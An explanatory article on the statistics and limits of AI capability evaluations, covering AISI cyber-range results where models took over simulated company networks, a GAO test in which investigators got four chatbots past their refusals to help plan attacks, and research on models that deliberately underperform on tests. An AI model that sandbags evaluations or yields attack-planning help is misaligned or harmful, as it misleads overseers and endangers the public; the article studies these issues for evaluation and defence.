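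Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a developer's security must withstand at least the abilities that testers have demonstrated. It should withstand more, but the test cannot establish how much more. They also warn that an ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another, which people often overlook when they hear "at least". Mythos Preview can do at least as well on The Last Ones as it did in April, but it may not be able to do the same to a real company.

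### Zero Energy

AISI's next cyber range, Zero Energy, was much harder. Unlike The Last Ones, this simulated network has "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI built it in five months with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and published the results on 1 December 2026. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found no complete route to the goal.

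The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate areas for ordinary business, management and research, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the network. To succeed, it had to obtain a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows computers in the research area. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models were given only this goal.

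Two OpenAI models reached the goal, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault in the testing equipment cut off one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

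AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI had built the network and tested most of the leading models, so its mistake is a good reason to be wary of anyone's guess about what an untested model can't do.

AISI wrote in a blog post that the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). Whether that is right depends on what conclusion the results are used to support, because some conditions of the test held the models back while others made the network easier to attack.

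| Held the models back | Made the network easier to attack |
|---|---|
| No human expert guided them | No security team, human or AI, responded to alarms |
| AISI could have given them better supporting software | AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords |
| They had a limited budget | The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards |
| They had no internet access | A badly configured router let them reach internal services too easily |

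The left-hand column supports AISI's description. GPT-6.2 Astra could presumably have broken into the same network faster with a human expert's help. The right-hand column limits what the floor covers. A bank whose staff watch its network day and night might stop every attempt, and AISI's result would still be correct.

The router error matters most, because AISI didn't intend it. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they never had to break into the outer machines. AISI says that they in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already got in. They still had no passwords and had to defeat the internal protections, which is impressive. But the runs are no evidence that the models could have got through the outer defences. AISI plans to correct the error and run tests that start both outside and inside the network, which would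 produce a separate lower bound for each part of the attack.

AISI had also disabled the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI builds into the public versions, so the result doesn't show how many criminals could get those versions to do the same work.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, handled these limits well. He said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He based that judgement partly on the poor security that the NCSC often finds in real organisations, which AISI's test does not measure.

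### How much ten attempts reveal

In May 2026, a month after the first test of Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version on The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The success rate had apparently doubled in a month, but with only ten attempts, luck could explain the difference.

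Each attempt is like the toss of a bent coin that lands on heads at some fixed but unknown rate. Three heads in ten tosses suggest a rate of 30%, but a coin with a rate of 20% or 50% could easily produce the same result. A **95% confidence interval** gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method is designed so that, over many experiments, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate.

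For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about one in forty such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For true rates outside this range, the corresponding results would be even rarer.

The intervals below follow from the published counts by the same method. They are not AISI's own figures.

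| Model and test | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, April version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, May version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal, but overlap doesn't always mean that a difference is due to chance, so it is better to compare the results directly. Together the versions had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, chance alone would split those successes with a gap of three or more, in either direction, about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore don't show whether the model improved or stayed the same. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version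 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had done so, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Two results that both suggest improvement make a real improvement more likely. Whatever the true success rates are, the three completions established for the first time that a model could complete Cooling Tower.

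A small sample can be enough when the difference is large. AISI's abstract doesn't give the number of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, but suppose there were only three. If Sol were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures among the 15 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455. No statistical method could separate the two Astra models by success rate, since neither failed a completed run, but the time they took separates them much better.

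The intervals also depend on which runs the tester counts. AISI left out the GPT-6 Astra run that the equipment fault had interrupted. Counting that run as a failure would have made the result 11 of 12 and lowered the bottom of the interval from 72% to about 62%. AISI's choice was reasonable, because the fault had nothing to do with the model. But testers should set rules for excluding runs before they see the results, since it is easier to find a reason to exclude a run that went badly.

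### When nothing goes wrong

Many tests look for rare failures, and the best possible result is finding none. Suppose a hospital asks its chatbot 300 questions about doses and gets no dangerous answers. This rules out a high failure rate, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is safe, because dangerous answers could still be frequent enough to worry most hospitals.

If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that it gives none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate reasonably consistent with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%. Unless *n* is very small, that rate is about 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**.

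| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that this rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

For the hospital, the upper bound is 1%. A chatbot that failed at that rate would give 10,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 good answers can't establish that.

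Very low failure rates are expensive to demonstrate. A tester would need three million trials without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million. That many runs would cost about $500 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy. Asking a model about doses is much cheaper, but someone who knows the right dose has to check the answers.

The rule also works only if the trials resemble real use and are independent. Three hundred rewordings of a question about paracetamol would give the hospital almost no evidence about the chatbot's answers on insulin. And they are closer to one trial than to 300, because a chatbot that knows the right dose will probably give it every time.

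The rule also gives no assurance against an attacker. Patients and doctors ask what they need to know, but an attacker looks for requests that the model handles wrongly and can keep trying. If a filter lets 1% of attempts through at random, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says its June addition to Fable 5 blocks over 99% of attempts that use one technique. Even a filter with that block rate needs another safeguard, such as monitoring that closes an account after repeated attempts.

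### Many runs of one task

The confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 74% to 100%, describes what would happen if AISI repeated the same test many times. It does not mean the model could break into at least 74% of hardened company networks.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model can always break into half of all companies' networks and never into the other half. Its true success rate across companies is 50%. A tester picks one network and attacks it 12 times. The model succeeds either every time, which gives an interval of 74% to 100%, or never, which gives 0% to 26%. Neither interval contains the true rate, although the tester did the arithmetic correctly. More runs on the same network would narrow the interval and move it further from 50%, because the tester would still have sampled only one company.

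Real results also vary a great deal between tasks. The consultancy Booz Allen tested nine leading models on two kinds of software flaw. All nine scored close to the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, but zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of working software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Repeating the test on the planted flaw would not have revealed this difference, however many times it was run.

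Even a test's own difficulty labels may be a poor guide to how a model will perform. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, and it solved none in the "elite" group. The hard challenges were apparently easier for the model than the medium ones. Irregular's experts could not fully predict the model's performance on their own tasks, so there is little reason to trust a simple extrapolation to other tasks.

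Testers can learn more from the same budget by running more tasks with fewer repetitions of each. Running 12 tests on each of ten networks would show how much success depends on the network, which 120 runs on Zero Energy alone could not do. AISI has developed two tools that help with this kind of work. HiBayES is a statistical method that accounts for grouped results, such as several runs of the same task. According to summaries published by AISI, optstop continues testing where the estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

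Statistics can't solve the whole problem, though. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that scores 60% on a standard test will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but that real tasks don't come from such a set. Nobody has a list of all company networks from which to draw a fair sample, and testers build the ones they can. Zero Energy runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins. To apply the result to a particular company, someone has to compare its network with AISI's and argue that the similarities matter more than the differences.

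### The covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether an ordinary customer could get a popular chatbot to help plan an attack. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the investigation, and the GAO published its report on 18 November 2026.

The GAO chose the four most widely used American chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It prepared two scenarios, one involving mass casualties and the other an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. It ran the tests in the spring of 2026. The companies did not know about the tests, so they could not prepare their products or watch the investigators' accounts more closely. The investigators used the versions available to any customer at the time, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

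MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested, and that each chatbot supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. All four refused at first, and the safeguards also included removing information and suspending an account. The investigators assembled attack plans from the answers, consulted experts and visited sites, and judged the plans "largely viable", although they contained mistakes such as inaccurate maps. The GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot had produced which plan.

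This was a safeguard test, so its result is a lower bound on what attackers can do. The investigators showed that people with their skills could get past each product's safeguards in under 12 hours. One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim such as "our safeguards stop determined misuse", and the GAO found one for each product. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

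The test is much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The GAO tested each chatbot once, and one success in one attempt is consistent with almost any success rate (the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%). Anthropic said that the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the products, and the GAO agreed. Even with more trials, a difference between chatbots tested on different scenarios might have come from the scenarios, since two chatbots faced one scenario and two faced the other.

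The GAO's test doesn't quite support Hassan's claim, reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), that a terrorist could log on to an AI platform and have "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The testers were professional investigators, who also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. The GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. This objection is serious, because the investigators' corrections could be what made a plan viable.

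The GAO also did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over one. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Only an uplift trial could answer Anthropic's question. But even if the same information was available elsewhere, the safeguards failed, because the companies had designed them to withhold it.

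A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, carry out the plan and avoid the police, and the GAO tested none of this. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. A company or the police might have caught a real plotter at that point, or the suspension might have come too late.

The companies say that they have strengthened their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI resubmitted the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. OpenAI ran this check itself, and the GAO did not verify the results in its report. The investigators had also adapted their requests to the older model, changing course when it refused, so resubmitting those requests shows only whether they still work. To find out whether different requests would succeed, someone would have to test GPT-6 Astra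 anew, with the same 12 hours and the same freedom to adapt.

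## Why failing to find a capability does not show it is absent

OpenAI's check on GPT-6 Astra showed only how the model handled one old list of requests. Similarly, a tester who looks for a dangerous skill and doesn't find it has shown only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and budget used in that test. Someone else may get the model to succeed under different conditions.

### The argument of December 2024

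The paper that Barnett and Thiergart published in December 2024 turns this problem into an argument about what tests can prove. Its target is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Many safety cases assume that a model probably can't do harm with a capability it never showed in testing. The argument against that assumption has four steps:

1. A success in a behavioural test sets a lower bound on what the model can do.
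2. A failure has two possible explanations: either the model lacks the capability, or the tester did not bring it out. No principled method tells a tester which is right.
3. After the test, other people can try new prompts, software and training, and some of them may get more out of the model than the tester did.
4. A failure therefore sets no upper bound, and a negative result does not guarantee safety.

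GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. After a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them when given one attempt at each and 100% when given several.

That example shows that failing a test does not guarantee a capability is absent. A failure can still be strong evidence of absence, depending on the test, although Barnett and Thiergart say it is not. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't take over a network. If a capable model would fail the test half the time, a failure lowers the probability that this model is capable from 50% to 33%. If a capable model would fail only one time in twenty, a failure lowers it to about 5%. Testers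 can estimate that failure rate from other models that have the skill, but a new model may need different handling to show it.

Failing to find a capability is weaker evidence of safety for some risks than for others. To assess the risk of misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that human attackers could elicit. But a model that acted against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

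### What elicitation involves

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find an error in a company's accounts. If asked only whether the accounts are correct, the model may give a vague answer. A better prompt tells it to compare every invoice with the bank statement. Tools such as a spreadsheet and a way to run code also help, because the model no longer has to add up long columns without them. The tester can also allow ten attempts instead of one, let a single attempt run for hours, or train the model further on a few hundred sets of accounts with known errors.

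*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's views, says that testers should aim to get the performance from a model that a motivated criminal could get with comparable effort. It also says that some further improvement is always possible, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

Improvements also turn up after a model's release, sometimes because someone notices a fault in how others have tested it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness, the software around the model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list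 of past moves and short notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction", which summarises earlier material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ChatGPT and the company's programming tool, Codex, already used both settings, so customers had a better set-up than the benchmark's testers.

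### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on games that it keeps from the public. In results published on 3 September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

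| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two published scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% from maximum effort and 99.9% from high effort. With both at the same setting, the gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort, 45 at high and 80 at low. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

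Spending more money would therefore not, by itself, have revealed what the model could do. A tester with only the Standard harness would have seen the score rise quickly from low to high effort, then gain less than four points in the last step. The tester might naturally have concluded that the model was close to its limit.

ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they have different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair. The other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Results from the Standard harness are a poor basis for claiming that a model can't do something, because that claim requires testing the model with the best set-up available.

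### What a larger budget buys

In March 2026 AISI and the testing firm Irregular published an experiment on their private cyber tasks, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than usual. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

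This pattern makes the last improvements very expensive. If each doubling adds five points, going from 2.5 million to 80 million tokens adds 25 points, and adding another 25 requires about 2.6 billion tokens. Single runs are still affordable, as AISI paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60, for runs of 50 million tokens. But a good estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

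AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports later results on the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. For an 80% success rate on cyber tasks, the leading models' horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. An agent with a fixed budget is therefore most likely to run out of tokens on the longest tasks, which are often the most worrying. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

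Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older models do, so a test with a token budget that was ample two years ago may now miss much of what a model can do.

More computing does not always improve results. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success at attack tasks rose with spending, but success on a benchmark for defenders did not. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can see whether an attack worked, but it may get no sign that its medical advice is wrong.

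That explanation does not fit every result. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR compared two popular commercial harnesses with its own general-purpose ones on software tasks, where agents can run their own code, and found no significant difference. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

A better harness sometimes only makes a model faster, but testers can't assume that extra time will make up for a poor one. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with a general-purpose harness, but most of the gap closed when both setups had up to 32 times the normal time. On ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning effort did not close the gap.

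### A tester against many users

Testing has a deadline and a budget that don't limit use after release. Two thousand curious users who each spent an hour would put in more time than ten testers working full-time through the 30 days in the June executive order. Most would repeat one another's ideas, and few would want to do harm, but a user who found a method that works could share it with the rest. Testers also have to think of all the likely methods, because an attacker needs only one.

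Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) illustrates what a test with a fixed budget can miss. The research organisation collected 68 unsolved questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

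Epoch AI then gave the same version of Astra larger budgets, more attempts and different set-ups, and it solved three more problems. These solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the model would have run out of money under the benchmark's $300 limit. Reaching five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

The extra money did not solve the other 63 problems. The 172 failed attempts on them are better evidence of difficulty than one failure each would be. Even so, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 problems had been solved by 29 October, including Astra's five and counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI solved many of the problems using another model, in a large release of proofs. Those proofs don't show that Astra could have done the same, but they do show that a list of things AI can't do can quickly go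 out of date.

Many separate users may even have an advantage over one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but after a certain point starting a fresh session helped more than extending the current one. Testers can also run many sessions, but they need some way to recognise a success. Success is easy to recognise in an attack on a computer but not in a recipe for a dangerous virus, so thousands of attempts at a recipe help a crowd of amateurs much less.

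### Better access than attackers

Testers also have advantages, since they can receive a model without safeguards, retrain it and ask its developer for help. If experts with these advantages fail to get a model to plan an attack, a criminal with an ordinary account will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse, provided that the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities.

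That condition is hard to meet. Testers have to use the advantages they have been promised, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that they can end up with worse tools than the public. Attackers must also be unable to get the weights, which rules out models such as Kimi K3. Even if a company keeps its weights private, a foreign intelligence service might steal them and may have better specialists than the testers.

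The reply is therefore most convincing when the model's weights are well protected, the concern is misuse by criminals of ordinary skill, and the testers have used the developer's harness as well as their own. It is weak when the weights are public.

### Safety margins

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) responds to Barnett and Thiergart by proposing that developers treat a test result as a lower bound on a model's capability and keep a conservative margin above it. Engineers use a similar margin when they build bridges to carry more than the expected load. With such a margin, a developer would act well before a test showed the dangerous capability itself.

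A safety margin works only if it is larger than the capability the testers missed. Suppose a developer decides that a ten-hour cyber time horizon would be dangerous, and its model manages two hours with 2.5 million tokens, which seems to leave a comfortable fivefold margin. This margin would have failed in AISI's results, where the horizon rose from two hours to 14 when the budget rose to 50 million tokens. A tenfold margin would have been enough in that case, but it might not be if the model were also given a new harness.

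AI testers have only a few measurements of the gap between what a test finds and what a model can do with a better setup, far less than bridge engineers know about how steel fails. METR found no clear gain from two commercial harnesses (the software that runs a model and gives it tools), while another harness, Naptime, raised a score fourteenfold. Nobody can predict where in that range the next model will fall.

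Developers have also said little about how they choose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for explaining how its assessments account for improvements made after training. It called for details of which improvements the developer had tried and which forecasts justified the size of its margin. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the margin is conservative or arbitrary.

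### Results far below a threshold

If a model falls far short on a test, that should count as some evidence that it lacks the capability, and the evidence is stronger if giving the model more time stops improving its results. For example, a model that can't write a working program is unlikely to be able to take over a company's network just because someone improves the prompt.

Buchanan and colleagues found that three small models with public weights solved more tasks as their time limit rose to 32 times the normal one, but their results levelled off below those of the larger models. For most models in the study, few attempts still ran out of time at that limit, so the remaining failures had other causes. The small Qwen models were an exception, which makes their plateau somewhat less certain.

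To be reassuring, a low score should stay low with several good harnesses and after an attempt at further training, and rise little with a much larger budget. Without these checks, it is much weaker evidence. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% looked like a large shortfall until the model was tested with Naptime. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Astra's slowing progress with the Standard harness shows that a plateau in one set-up may disappear in another. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that barely fails at each part of a task may learn the missing parts from its instructions and examples while it works. This is less likely if the model fails badly at most of the parts.

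### Predicting from trends

If performance rises smoothly, testers could measure it at several small budgets and extend the curve to a large one. *When Agents Slow Down* supports this idea, because the gains it measured never grew faster than the logarithm of the budget for long. Testers could then estimate what an attacker with ten times the money would achieve, as long as the attacker used a similar harness. AISI is working on such forecasts but still lists their reliability as an open question.

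Predicting the next model's capabilities from earlier models is harder. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber horizons at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. A developer allowing for six months of progress would have expected horizons to grow by a factor of 1.7 on the earlier estimate and 2.4 on the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not present its curve as a prediction, and its doubling time also depends on the token budget. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

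Predictions also assume that warning signs appear before a dangerous capability does. A developer who plans to stop when a model can do half of a dangerous task needs that ability to appear some time before the ability to do the whole task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two could arrive together, for example if a single improvement in training produced both.

Forecasts can still be useful despite these problems if the tester states the assumption behind them. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that further development would pose low risk for the threats it studied if trends held for the next six months. It added that it could not rule out a break in those trends, and that it had relied partly on OpenAI's own statements.

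### Looking inside the model

The December 2024 argument is about tests of behaviour, so in principle it may not apply to evidence from inside the model. If researchers could tell from a model's weights that it had never learned something, they would not need to try every prompt. No current method can do this for a broad skill such as hacking.

Testers can already alter a model and see what changes. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes adding random noise to the weights of models that conceal an ability. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that something was holding it back. In one set of experiments, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Retraining can also reveal a concealed ability. Researchers trained models to act much weaker unless the prompt contained a password, and retraining them on a few good demonstrations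 often recovered the ability without the password.

Adding noise to a model and retraining it can both expose abilities that a test of the unchanged model would miss, including when the model deliberately underperforms. But both methods look for abilities that the model already has and is suppressing. If a model falls short only because it lacks a good harness, adding noise may not reveal what it could do with better tools. Retraining also needs examples, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

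### How to state a negative finding

A negative finding is useful when readers can tell how hard the testers tried and when the finding stops applying. Few publications give that information. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic evaluations of language models. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of testing, and 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was switched on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits the test conditions.

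A defensible finding names the exact model, the task, the access, the harnesses, the budget and the results at smaller budgets. It compares the shortfall with gaps that testers have measured before, and it gives conditions under which someone must repeat the test. For an invented model, it might read like this:

> Between 2 and 27 November 2026, six testers tried to get the 1 November version of Model A to carry out a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network with 20 machines and no defenders. The developer removed the model's refusals and filters. The testers used three harnesses, including the developer's own, and retrained a copy of the model on 200 solved exercises. Model A never completed the attack. In its best set-up it made 40 attempts of up to 200 million tokens each, and the furthest reached step 9. The average attempt reached step 5 at 10 million tokens and step 7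 at both 50 million and 200 million. The other set-ups levelled off at step 6 or 7. Forty failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7% under these conditions. In earlier tests of similar models, a better harness or a larger budget added at most eight steps, which would take Model A's best attempt to step 17. The testers therefore consider it unlikely that a criminal group without access to the weights could use Model A to complete this attack unaided in the next three months. They did not test it with a human expert's guidance or on other kinds of network. This finding expires on 27 February 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, if anyone publishes or steals the weights, or if a new harness takes a similar model more than eight steps further.

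## Faulty tests, and models that recognise or game them

The finding about Model A would mean little if a mistake in the simulated network had made step 10 impossible, or if the model had recognised the exercise and deliberately underperformed. Faults in tests are common, and auditors can often prove them. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to prove, and some of the most useful evidence about it comes from models that researchers trained to underperform.

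### Whether a score measures the thing named

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. AI benchmarks are supposed to measure abilities such as "reasoning" or "world knowledge". El Filali and Bedar call this the most fragile kind of evaluation, because such abilities have no widely accepted definition even in people.

The scoring method can also measure the wrong thing. ROUGE, a common score for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text. If the reference reads "the drug does not cause liver damage", a summary that drops "not" would get nearly full marks for the opposite claim. Multiple-choice tests can favour models that suit the format. A model may pick the right dose from four options and still fail to mention it when a doctor describes a patient.

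Even a test with a sensible task can give misleading scores. **Contamination** happens when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer without working it out. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case a model loses marks for correct answers. As models improve, they approach the test's **ceiling**, where scores no longer distinguish them. El Filali and Bedar, drawing on the benchmark designer Ofir Press, consider a new benchmark obsolete if the best model already scores 80% at launch. They recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%.

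These faults can combine. Suppose the key to a 100-question test contains five wrong answers. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95. If another model scores 98, it must have given at least three of the key's wrong answers, and it may well have seen the key in training.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used since 2024 to show how good their models are. Each problem comes from a real issue in an open-source project. The model gets the description and the project's code, and its solution has to pass tests it cannot see. Three engineers independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set, so it should have had unusually few faulty problems.

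By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each problem and that they found serious faults in at least 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as the name of a new function. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that were not in the description.

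The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a good model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the set would be faulty. The true share may be higher, because an audit of failures finds tests that are too strict but mostly misses tests that are too lenient, which let bad solutions pass.

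OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some original solutions or problem descriptions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description left out. Thirty-one problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

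El Filali and Bedar praise SWE-bench, the larger set from which OpenAI selected these problems, because fixing bugs is an everyday task for programmers. That is a good reason to like it, but many of the faults also arise because the tasks come from real projects. The programmers who wrote the tests wanted to check one particular change, which they had often discussed at length with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for every other solution. The projects are also public, so their code ends up in training data.

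OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but later audited that test and withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and that only those were reviewed further. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by software engineers, five per task, found 249.

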